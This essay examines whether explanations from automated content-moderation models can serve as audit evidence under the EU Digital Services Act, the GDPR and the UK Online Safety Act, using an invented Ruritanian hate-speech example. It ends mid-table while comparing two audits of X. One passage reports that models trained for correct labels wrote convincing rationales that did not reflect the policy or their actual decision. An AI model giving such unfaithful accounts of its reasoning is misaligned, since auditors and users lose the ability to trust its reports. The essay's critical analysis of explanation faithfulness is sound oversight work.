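# Model explanations as audit evidence in the regulation of automated content moderation

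## What are model explanations, and what would an auditor use them for?

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform to leave up, take down, show to fewer people, or put behind a warning label. Large platforms use software for much of this work. A moderation model is the classifier or language model whose output decides, or helps decide, what happens to a post. An explanation is any statement of why the model gave a particular output, such as a set of marked words, a rule, or a paragraph of reasons.

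CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a Brussels research centre on regulation, points out that researchers developed most explanation techniques for data scientists who wanted to find faults in their own models. It counts regulators, judges and auditors as a separate audience. This audience has become more important because laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) require platforms to give users reasons for moderation decisions and require the largest platforms to undergo independent audits. An auditor needs audit evidence, meaning information that can support a conclusion about compliance. Whether an explanation can serve as audit evidence depends on the conclusion and on how the platform made the decision.

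### From written policy to appeal

In an invented example, a platform's published policy contains the clause "Do not attack people on the basis of their national origin." A user writes, "Ruritanian landlords are parasites. Send them all home." (Ruritania is a fictional country.) The moderation model scores the post 0.91, which is above the platform's threshold of 0.80 for this clause, so the platform's software removes the post and sends the user one sentence: "We removed your post because it attacks people on the basis of their national origin." The user can appeal.

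*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study from the streaming company Spotify, describes how platforms turn broad rules like the published clause into product-specific policies and then into detailed guidelines for the people who label examples. The model's score is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it associates the post with a violation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta in which engineers calibrate the threshold on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training and used for tuning. They aim for a target level of precision (the share of flagged posts that really violate the policy) or recall (the share of violating posts that the model catches). A threshold of 0.80 therefore can't be derived from the wording of the clause.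 *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) opens with Mark Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2025 that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down. At a threshold of 0.95, the Ruritanian post would stay up under the same clause and with the same score.

According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Kayyali adds that platforms have run hate speech classifiers with two cut-offs, a lower one that sends the post to a person and a very high one that triggers automatic removal. An explanation of the model therefore accounts for the score of 0.91, but not for the 0.80 cut-off or what the platform does with posts that score above it.

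The user cannot tell whether the sentence in the notice came from a template tied to the clause, a reviewer, or a language model.

According to European Commission figures cited in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), users contested roughly 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them. A reversal shows that the platform no longer stands by the outcome, but not what went wrong the first time. The Commission also found provisionally in October 2025 that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not say why they were appealing, and Meta has since committed to adding a text box and room for three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Sources differ on who decides these appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement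 with AI* (2026) assigns the final decision on disabled accounts to people, while Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI. If a second model decides the appeal, an auditor has to account for two automated decisions.

### Where the rule sits

The rule in a trained classifier is implicit. Human annotators label thousands of posts according to the guidelines, and training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the labels. The clause on national origin never enters the system as text. Palla and colleagues give two reasons the learned rule can differ from the written one. Annotators disagree about how to label a post, and relabelling the old examples is often impractical when the platform revises its guidelines. A classifier can therefore keep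 enforcing an old version of a clause after the notice has begun citing the new one.

A platform can instead give a language model the policy itself, in a prompt that also contains an instruction and the post, and the model returns a verdict. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that this "policy-as-prompt" method appeals to platforms because they can change their moderation by editing a sentence, with no retraining. Platforms are moving toward this method. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, connect the shift to the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) relays a report that Meta is rerouting more of its human review requests to language models. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian fall between the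 two designs because they are language models trained specifically to label text as harmful or harmless.

The policy-as-prompt design lets an auditor read the rule the model was given, but a clause can be in the prompt without governing the verdict. Palla and colleagues warn that small formatting changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can shift a model's outputs, which should not happen if only the policy's meaning mattered.

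A score of 0.91 from a model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict is also a different kind of measurement from a 0.91 from a classifier. Liu and colleagues found that such a model's probabilities bunch near 0 and 1, because the reasoning usually contains the conclusion already. They smooth the scores by averaging over several sampled lines of reasoning.

### Four kinds of explanation for one post

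An explanation can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour over many decisions. All four kinds below are local. The Ruritanian post and the numbers given for it are invented.

**Marked words.** The explanation highlights the words that raised or lowered the score. A common way to find them is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It works in four steps:

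1. Make many copies of the post, each with some words deleted at random: "Ruritanian landlords are. Send them home", "landlords are parasites", and so on.
2. Run every copy through the model and record the score.
3. Give more weight to copies that stay close to the original post.
4. Fit a simple sum to the results: a baseline plus a fixed amount for each word present. The best fit is the one with the smallest weighted squared gap between the sum and the model's real scores, and a cap on the number of words keeps it readable.

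For the example, LIME might return a baseline of 0.26, plus 0.34 for "parasites", 0.28 for "Ruritanian" and 0.08 for "home", minus 0.05 for "landlords". These add up to 0.91, so removing "parasites" should lower the score to about 0.57, well under the threshold.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed what such a list can reveal. They used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy, and found that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism group. No accuracy figure would have exposed this. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's statement that its newer systems make on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans, but a model can reach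 that average on the wrong grounds too.

A sum of word scores is particularly weak as an explanation in moderation because it cannot express that two conditions must both be met. The clause on national origin, for instance, requires both an attack and a national group as its target. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that scores for single words cannot capture words that matter jointly, and describes methods that score pairs of words or phrases instead. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. The random deletions add further uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

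An explanation can give the **smallest change that reverses the decision**. If "Ruritanian" is replaced with "Greedy", the score drops to 0.55 and the post stays up. *CELL your Model* (2024) defines such an explanation as a statement that the classifier gave one label because it would have given another if the input had been slightly different. Anyone with access to the model can easily check the result by running the altered post. But the explanation identifies only one change that moves the score across the threshold, and there may be many.

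A **contrastive rule** names what supported a decision and what weighed against it, for example "violating BECAUSE attack on a national group, call for expulsion DESPITE complaint about landlords". The format comes from *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's CLoVE method, one language model proposes the concepts and a second, the verifier model, rejects those that the important words do not support. In one of the paper's examples, the question "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" is labelled harmful BECAUSE of a request to make a weapon DESPITE the video game context. The DESPITE half is useful to whoever maintains the policy because it points to an exception the policy may lack.

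**The model's own written reasons** are the text a language model produces when asked to justify its verdict, such as "The post compares people from Ruritania to parasites and demands their expulsion, which attacks them for their national origin." Sun distinguishes systems that predict and then explain, systems that explain and then predict, and systems that produce both together. If the system predicts first, the verdict is already part of the input when the model writes its reasons, so those reasons cannot have influenced the verdict.

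### Convincing and false

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model behaves on the input, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that faithfulness matters particularly when someone uses an explanation as evidence about why a model behaved as it did.

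Suppose two platforms remove the Ruritanian post, each with a model that scores it 0.91, and each sends the user the same sentence about national origin. A tester then submits "Ruritanian landlords are wonderful." The first model scores it 0.12. The second scores it 0.88, because nearly every post in its training data that contained the word "Ruritanian" was labeled "hateful". The stated reason is therefore false for the second model, since the attack had almost nothing to do with its score. Someone looking only at the removed post would find nothing wrong, because the sentence describes the post correctly and the removal was right under the policy. The error harms people who write harmless posts containing the word, such as one about a Ruritanian bakery.

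Experiments support the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to make a model's explanations match the evidence people consider relevant, and found that making explanations more plausible did not reliably make them more faithful to the model's decision process. In work closer to moderation, Liu and colleagues trained models on worked examples and then rewarded them for correct labels. The models produced well-structured rationales for the right answer, even when those rationales were not grounded in the policy in the prompt. The reward was for the label, so it did not encourage correct reasons.

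A faithful explanation may not be reassuring. For the second model, it would mark "Ruritanian" and little else, and an auditor would learn more from it than from the polished sentence. How to measure faithfulness is contested, because different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Four claims an auditor might want to support

An auditor holding the notice, the score and an explanation could try to support any of four claims.

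| Claim | In the example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The platform gave a reason | The user received a sentence citing the clause on national origin | No notice, or a notice without a reason |
| 2. Certain features influenced this decision | "Ruritanian" and "parasites" pushed the score over 0.80 | The score barely moves when those words change |
| 3. The system applied the published rule | The post came down because it attacks people for their national origin | The system also removes harmless posts about Ruritanians |
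| 4. The system applies the rule consistently across decisions | The same attack on any other nationality also comes down | The same sentence about another nationality stays up |

The notice alone is enough to settle claim 1, even if it is a template. A local explanation is the natural evidence for claim 2, if the explanation is faithful.

Claim 3 is harder to test because the same features fit more than one rule. High weights on "Ruritanian" and "parasites" are consistent with the clause on national origin, but also with a cruder rule, "remove any insult that appears near a nationality", which would take down "My Ruritanian neighbour called the mosquitoes parasites." An explanation of the original post cannot show which rule the model applied, so the auditor has to try other posts or, where the model receives the policy as text, alter the clause and see whether the verdict changes accordingly.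 The clause a model cites does not establish which rule it applied either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared the rules that different models cited from the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. For one pair of models, the correlation between their citations was 0.87 on posts where they agreed about the decision and 0.48 where they disagreed. That could mean that each model interprets the policy differently, or that each picks a clause to suit its verdict. Human annotators agreed only modestly on the right decision and the right supporting clause (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 and 0.25 respectively), so there is sometimes no settled rule against which to test claim 3.

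Claim 4 concerns more than any single post. Consistent outcomes would not prove it, because a model could consistently apply an unpublished rule, such as removing every mention of Ruritanians. A global explanation might help, but an auditor can also work from outcomes alone. *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight current moderation systems on slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed, so the same word can be an insult or a sign of belonging. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) had annotators label tweets under Twitter's hateful conduct policy to examine how consistently the platform enforced it. Such a comparison can show that similar posts were treated differently without requiring an explanation of any individual decision, but the auditor then needs other evidence to find the cause.

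## What must platforms explain under the law, and what counts as audit evidence?

In the EU, the notice about the Ruritanian post falls under Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which requires a hosting service to give the user a statement of reasons. Six other provisions of the Act affect what a platform must explain about its automated moderation and to whom.

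| Article | What the platform must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A report, at least once a year, covering the purposes of its automated tools, indicators of their accuracy, their possible rate of error and any safeguards | The public |
| 17 | A statement of reasons for each restriction of a post, payment or account | The affected user |
| 24(5) | The same statements, without personal data, for the Transparency Database | The European Commission, which publishes them |
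| 37 | Access to data and premises, and answers to questions, for a yearly independent audit | The auditor |
| 40(3) | On request, an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems | The Commission or the national regulator where the platform is established |
| 69 | Access to, and explanations of, its algorithms, IT systems, data handling and business practices during an inspection | Commission officials and the experts who accompany them |
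| 72 | Access to, and explanations of, its databases and algorithms when the Commission orders it | The Commission and any experts it appoints |

Article 17 applies to hosting services of every size, while Articles 15 and 24(5) exempt most small companies. Articles 37, 40, 69 and 72 concern only very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Reasons for the user

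A statement of reasons must describe the restriction, give the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, disclose any use of automated means, and tell the user how to contest the outcome. If the platform acted under its own policy, it must also cite the clause and explain why it considers the post incompatible with that clause. The sentence in the example gives only a ground. The platform would have to add that software found and removed the post, and that the user can appeal.

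Article 17 mixes two kinds of reason. The facts "relied on" are part of how the platform reached its decision. The explanation of why a post is incompatible with a clause can be a justification written afterwards, using only the post and the policy. In the case of the model that scored almost any mention of Ruritanians as hateful, the notice gave a sound justification for the decision but was wrong about what had driven the score.

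A lawyer for that platform could reply that the post did break the clause and that the user had everything she needed for an appeal. Article 17(4) gives this reply some support. It requires a statement to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible and to let the user make effective use of the available remedies, but it doesn't mention the inner workings of a model. The reply is much weaker for the Ruritanian bakery owner. If the platform removes her harmless post and gives the same sentence as its reason, she will argue that she attacked nobody, unaware that the fault lies in how the model treats one word.

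A list of marked words would not satisfy Article 17 by itself because it cites no clause. A contrastive rule comes closer, and a language model's written reasons fit the required form best. However, the platform does not have to show that those reasons influenced the decision.

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means, so a platform that left an appeal entirely to a second model would breach the Act.

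### Figures for the public and explanations for regulators

The accuracy indicators in Article 15 concern outcomes. Under Article 42, very large platforms must publish them every six months and break them down by official EU language. A platform can calculate an error rate by comparing its decisions with those of human reviewers, without explaining any decision. The removal of the Ruritanian post would count as correct for both models in the earlier comparison. A high error rate on posts about Ruritanians would expose the faulty model, but Article 15 doesn't require a breakdown by subject.

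Under Article 24(5), researchers and competitors can see statements of reasons in bulk. They can count how often a platform cites a clause and how often it reports using automated means. Platforms must keep personal data out of their submissions, and users' posts often contain some, so researchers and competitors can't compare the reason with the post.

Article 40(3) best fits a global explanation. It covers "algorithmic systems", a broader term than "model", so an answer about the Ruritanian post would have to include the 0.80 threshold and the software that turns a score into a removal. It also covers testing, so a regulator can ask what rule the platform believes its model applies and how it found out. LIME weights for a single post could illustrate such an answer but not replace it.

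Article 69 lets the Commission ask the same questions on the spot and lets officials record the explanations they receive, while Article 72 lets it ask them over a longer period of monitoring. Under Article 74, the Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its annual worldwide turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, or for failing to correct a misleading answer from a member of staff. To fine a company for a false explanation, the Commission has to establish that the explanation was false.

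The yearly audit under Article 37 covers all the duties in the Act's due diligence chapter, including Articles 15, 17 and 24(5). It also covers Article 14(4), which requires platforms to apply their own terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. That paragraph is the main source of legal force for the claims that a platform applied its published rule and did so consistently.

### What an auditor may use

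The detailed rules for these audits are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Four of its definitions determine where a model explanation fits:

- **Audit evidence** is any information that the auditor uses to support its findings, conclusions and opinion. It includes data from documents, databases and IT systems, interviews, and the results of tests.
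- An **audit procedure** is any technique that the auditor applies in the audit, from collecting data to choosing and applying methods. Issuing the opinion or the report does not count as one.
- A **test** consists of measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems, through which the auditor assesses compliance.
- A **substantive analytical procedure** is a method of assessing information in order to infer compliance or the risks to the audit.

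An explanation qualifies as audit evidence under the first definition as soon as an auditor relies on it, regardless of its origin or truth. Its origin and truth do affect which procedure the auditor has carried out. An auditor who studies a list of word weights supplied by the platform for the Ruritanian post is performing a substantive analytical procedure, while one who deletes the words and runs the altered posts through the model is performing a test. Both procedures can produce the same list of numbers, but the auditor sees how the model behaved only in the test.

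Article 11 requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient to reduce the risks of the audit, and reliable according to the auditor's professional judgment and scepticism. The preamble applies these standards to evidence from every source, including the platform. The regulation defines a "misstatement" as an intentional or unintentional omission, misrepresentation or error in what the platform reports to the auditor. An unfaithful explanation seems to fit this definition even if the engineers who supplied it believed it. The definition also covers the testing environment, so a platform that let the auditor experiment on an older version of its model would also be making a misstatement.

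Auditors must reach their conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute, without giving a percentage. Suppose an auditor draws 300 notices at random from a million removals and finds no false reasons. If 1 percent of the million notices, or 10,000, gave false reasons, the auditor would still see this result about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). Article 12 requires the auditor to justify the sample size and make the sample representative, with attention to vulnerable groups and minorities where appropriate. A random sample might contain no posts about Ruritanians. The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false reason on sight, which the bakery case suggests is hard.

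### When an auditor has to test the model

Before the audit procedures begin, platforms must explain to the auditor the relevant algorithmic systems and how they interact. They must then give the auditor access to data, staff, IT systems and testing environments, and enough help to carry out tests. The preamble adds training material and guidance that outside contractors use to moderate content. For the Ruritanian post, an auditor could ask for the classifier, the threshold, the guidelines used to label the training data and an engineer to explain them.

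It is less clear whether the auditor must experiment on the model. The preamble singles out content moderation systems among those that need careful methods, mentions generative models and classifiers, and says that methods for algorithmic systems should include tests. Its examples are sandbox tests, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and independent reproduction of a platform's accuracy figures. Article 10(5), which is binding, requires less. The auditor must always test the platform's internal controls, the processes it uses to monitor its own compliance, but must test compliance itself, including by testing algorithms, only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary.

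An auditor who finds the controls in good order and the explanation persuasive may have no doubts, and so may never test the explanation by submitting "Ruritanian landlords are wonderful." An auditor who knew that plausible explanations are often unfaithful would have reason to doubt it from the start. The European Commission's regulation leaves such doubts to the auditor's professional judgment.

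The platform also has some influence over what the auditor measures. Under Article 10(2), auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform's benchmark for Article 17 were that 99 percent of notices cite a clause, an auditor could confirm the figure and reach a positive conclusion without examining why the model removed anything. The regulation does allow auditors to criticise a benchmark through a "positive with comments" conclusion and to choose their own methods. But a platform has little reason to volunteer a benchmark that requires notices to match the model's behaviour.

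Article 10(6) is stricter about information that a platform must report publicly, and obliges the auditor to assess whether it is free from material error or omission. This clearly covers the accuracy indicators of Article 15. It arguably also covers the reasons in the Transparency Database, in which case an auditor would have to check whether they are true as well as whether the platform submitted them on time. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance on a duty must explain why in the report. This would be more informative than a positive conclusion based on untested explanations.

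### Professional standards on evidence from the audited company

Accounting firms bring their own standards to this work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues ISAE 3000, which covers assurance engagements that do not concern historical financial statements, and ISA 500, which covers evidence in financial audits.

In these standards, information is relevant if it is logically connected to what the auditor wants to establish. LIME weights for the Ruritanian post are relevant to which words moved the score, but hardly relevant to whether the platform treats other nationalities the same way. Reliability depends on where the information came from and how the auditor obtained it. As a rule of thumb, ISA 500 ranks evidence from independent outside sources above the company's own records, evidence the auditor gathered directly above evidence obtained second-hand, and documents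 above spoken answers. Asking staff questions is not usually enough on its own.

ISA 500 requires auditors to evaluate whether information that the audited company produced is reliable enough for their purpose. This can include obtaining evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and judging whether it is sufficiently precise and detailed. A model explanation from the platform is information of this kind.

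An auditor can check an ordinary business record, such as a list of unpaid invoices, by tracing entries back to the invoices and confirming that none are missing. Similarly, an auditor can check that a log of explanations has an entry for every removal and that each entry matches the notice the user received. The log could pass both checks and still be wrong about the model, because they only compare one record with another. Checking whether the explanations are accurate requires an experiment that compares them with the model's behaviour.

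Under ISAE 3000, an assurance engagement needs suitable criteria, which should, among other things, lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "The stated reason must be faithful to the model" does not yet meet that condition if, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, faithfulness tests can disagree about which explanation is better. An auditor could make the criterion workable by specifying the test in advance, for example that the model's score must fall below the threshold when the features named in the notice are removed. Two auditors could then apply the test in the same way, though they might still disagree about whether it was the right one.

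### The procedure and principles actually applied

EU data protection law comes closer than the DSA to requiring a faithful explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring.

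A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. The calculation described in the explanation did not produce the result she was contesting.

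The Court of Justice of the EU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and had to let her understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. If the actual profiling result differed from the one the company had reported to her, the company had to explain the difference.

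The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. The judgment is much less definite about proof. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the data, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court then asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can determine whether it is accurate. The Court of Justice's answer contains no such condition, so the ruling lets CK demand a true explanation without giving her the means to verify it.

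The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to reporting the smallest change that reverses a decision. For the Ruritanian post, the platform would report that the text would have stayed up if it had said "Greedy" instead of "Ruritanian". That statement is short and intelligible, but it would probably be true of both models in the earlier comparison, so a user can receive a correct explanation of this kind and still not learn which rule the platform applied.

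Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, as a platform might to protect its classifier from people who want to evade it. The Court rejected the Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority could also use the information to compare the short explanation with the system behind it, though the ruling requires it only to weigh the interests and decide on access.

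### Automated moderation under the GDPR

The judgment helps the user in the example only if it covers the removal. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only under certain exceptions, such as when EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards.

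The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. Some respondents to the 2025 draft objected to applying Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the draft's attention to error rates in machine-learning moderation tools and to the risks those errors create at scale.

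The EDPB (2026) reports that, after consultation, it changed its guidelines to recognise content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and to treat the DSA as supplying the safeguards that the exception for legally authorised decisions requires. This gives platforms a way to remove content fully automatically without the user's consent. The change appears in the section on notices from people who report illegal content, and it is uncertain how far it applies to removals that don't follow such a notice. In the Ruritanian case, nobody reported the post, and the platform acted under its own policy. It is harder to argue that EU law authorises a removal when the law does not prohibit the content.

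The right to an explanation probably survives even where the exception for legally authorised decisions applies, because the GDPR attaches it to automated decisions of the type described in Article 22, not only to unlawful ones. A platform could still argue for a weaker duty. The Court of Justice of the EU based much of its reasoning on the rights in Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision, and that paragraph does not govern legally authorised decisions. The platform would then argue that the DSA's statement of reasons and complaint system serve as the safeguards instead. If a court agreed, the looser requirements of Article 17 of the DSA could replace the "actually applied" standard.

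Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how seriously the decision affects the person. Losing one post about landlords may not be serious enough, but losing an account she uses to earn a living might well be. The EDPB takes a similar approach to recommender systems and does not rule out that showing someone particular content could be a "decision" when the consequences are serious. The guidelines also call on data protection authorities and DSA regulators to consult each other, which would help if a platform gave them different explanations of the same model.

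### Ofcom's powers in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, investigate for itself or appoint someone to do so, but does not require an annual independent audit. Section 100 allows Ofcom to demand information and to view remotely, in real time, how a service's systems and algorithms operate, including the results of a test that Ofcom specifies. Section 104 provides for a report by a "skilled person" at the provider's expense. Under Schedule 12, Ofcom can inspect premises and issue an audit notice, which can require the company to let officials observe its systems at work. It is an offence to knowingly or recklessly give Ofcom materially false information.

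Ofcom could thus choose a set of posts about different nationalities and watch the Ruritanian classifier score them. Under the ordering in ISA 500, this would be strong evidence because the regulator would obtain it directly, although the result would depend on whether the company connected Ofcom to the same model and threshold that its users face. Neither the Online Safety Act nor the DSA defines a faithful explanation, but the Online Safety Act has the advantage that Ofcom can ask to see how the classifier behaves without starting from the company's account.

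### A duty to give reasons without a test of faithfulness

None of these laws specifies how to determine whether a stated reason matches what a model did. They require no experiment, set no minimum score and don't specify who must prove the match. The requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" and the fines for misleading information both depend on being able to tell a true explanation from a false one, but they leave the method to the authority, the court or the auditor.

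There is a reasonable case for not writing a faithfulness metric into law. A classifier with a threshold and a language model with the policy in its prompt need different experiments, and a metric chosen in 2022 would have suited the classifier. A fixed metric would also give platforms a target to optimise, without ensuring that their explanations became more faithful in other respects. But under an open standard, the platform can supply an explanation, a benchmark and perhaps a favourable test, and an auditor paid by the platform decides whether to look further. Article 44 of the DSA allows a compromise, because it directs the Commission to support voluntary standards for audits of very large platforms. Such a standard could require auditors to name the faithfulness test they used and report its result, without prescribing one test for every kind of model.

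## What explanations have regulators and auditors received so far?

The largest collection of platform explanations is the European Commission's Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million records from eight social media platforms in its first 100 days.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) describes the form a platform fills in for each record. The most important of its 35 fields are the ground for the decision, which is either a law or the platform's own terms, and a mandatory category chosen from a list of seventeen. Fourteen of the categories name a type of harm or illegality, such as "Animal welfare" or "Violence", and three are catch-alls. For the Ruritanian post, the platform would give its terms as the ground, choose the category for illegal or harmful speech, disclose that software made the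 decision, and paste in its sentence about national origin. The form has no field for the score of 0.91 or the threshold of 0.80.

### Generic reasons

Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and estimated that more than 99.8 percent relied on the platform's own terms and not on a law. Such statements can still be specific. The Ruritanian notice, for example, would fall within the 99.8 percent, and it names a particular clause. Ranucci and colleagues also use the figure as the share of statements filed under the catch-all category for "other" breaches of terms, but the ground and the category are separate fields, so the figure doesn't measure that share.

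Platforms' use of the rest of the form provides better evidence of vagueness. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies of the database. Platforms rarely fill in the optional field that links to the rule they applied, and mostly omit the explanation of why content is illegal. Groesch and colleagues found that nearly half of the platforms they analysed supplied nothing meaningful beyond the mandatory category. Eßer and Spanakis tried to link TikTok's statements to clauses in its terms, annotated 100 of them by hand, and concluded that both the statements and the clauses were often too broad.

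A record that does not cite a specific clause is a more basic problem for an auditor than an unfaithful explanation. The auditor cannot test whether a system applied the published rule without knowing which rule the platform claims to have applied, and a record that cites only "a violation of our terms" is too vague to be proved false.

### Conflicting accounts of automation

Some of the records also conflict with what the same platforms publish elsewhere. According to Tessa and colleagues, X reported some automated moderation in its transparency reports but none in its database records. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

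The platforms may have used different definitions. A company might call the removal of the Ruritanian post "partially automated" because a person chose the threshold. Whatever caused the conflict, an auditor who trusted the database would conclude that there was no fully automated decision to explain.

Tessa and colleagues propose two checks. The first recomputes the totals in a transparency report from the individual records and flags any mismatch. This was laborious when platforms published their figures in PDFs and charts. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes a uniform spreadsheet template, with the first reports due at the end of February 2026. Even so, a 2026 preprint by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, cited by Ranucci and colleagues, found that platforms still follow different procedures. Because the platform supplies both the records and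 the totals, the check can show only whether they agree.

In the second check, a regulator or approved researcher would obtain the original posts, use AI tools to classify them, reconstruct the statement of reasons each one should have received, and compare it with the statement on file. This would detect a reason that doesn't fit the post, but not the problem with the Ruritanian model, which reacts to the word "Ruritanian" and little else, because the reconstructed statement would also cite an attack on people for their national origin.

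### Do the categories match the platforms' rules?

Ranucci and colleagues asked whether the database's categories match platforms' own rules. In July 2026 they retrieved 480 documents from a second Commission database, which stores platforms' terms and conditions. They kept 447 after dropping documents that were purely procedural or not in English. The documents covered 31 services, including Facebook and Wikipedia.

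The researchers split the documents at their headings into passages of up to 8,000 characters and gave each passage to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. The prompt contained all seventeen categories, their official sub-categories and 20 worked examples. The model could assign several categories to a passage and had to quote the text that supported each one. It made 6,225 assignments, of which 1,330 (21.4 percent) were to the catch-all for other breaches of terms. It often assigned the catch-all alongside a specific category, including 352 times with scams, although a platform should need the catch-all only when no specific category fits.

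The categories also fit some services much better than others. Unsafe products made up 17.5 percent of assignments for online shops and 0.2 percent for adult sites in the paper's text, but 20.5 and 0.4 percent in its table.

These counts are weak evidence. One of the researchers, who has no formal legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. The model had found at least one category in 60 of them, but the annotator agreed that a category applied in only 37 of those. On the exact categories, about three in ten of the model's labels matched the annotator's (precision 0.298), and the model found fewer than half of the labels the annotator had chosen (recall 0.425). For the catch-all category, precision was 0.12. With one annotator, one model and one prompt, the researchers can't tell whether the categories are unclear, the model was wrong or the annotator was, and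 they call the patterns suggestive.

Their best evidence is visible in the form itself, without a classifier. The catch-all category, "other violation", has its own sub-categories for nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, all of which overlap with specific categories. Every breach of a specific rule also breaches the platform's terms, so "illegal or harmful speech" and "other violation" would both fit the Ruritanian post. Two honest platforms could file the same removal differently, so an auditor can't treat the category as evidence of which rule the system applied.

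Ranucci and colleagues suggest a new mandatory field for the kind of rule enforced, such as a commercial or an eligibility rule. That would make records more informative, but a platform could fill in the field correctly without knowing why its model gave a high score. Their study compares texts and does not examine enforcement, though they cite Wagner and colleagues, who found that written terms accounted for only a fraction of one platform's removals.

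### Two audits of X

The yearly audits should examine the systems more directly. X's first two audits reached different conclusions on several of the duties that concern explanations. The first, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, by the consultancy FTI Consulting, covers the year to August 2024. The second, by the accounting firm BDO, covers August 2024 to June 2025.

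| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the terms fairly (Article 14(4)) | Found inconsistencies; accounts that were verified or had large followings seemed to get different treatment | X complied |
| Report on moderation and automated tools (Article 15) | Negative | Positive |
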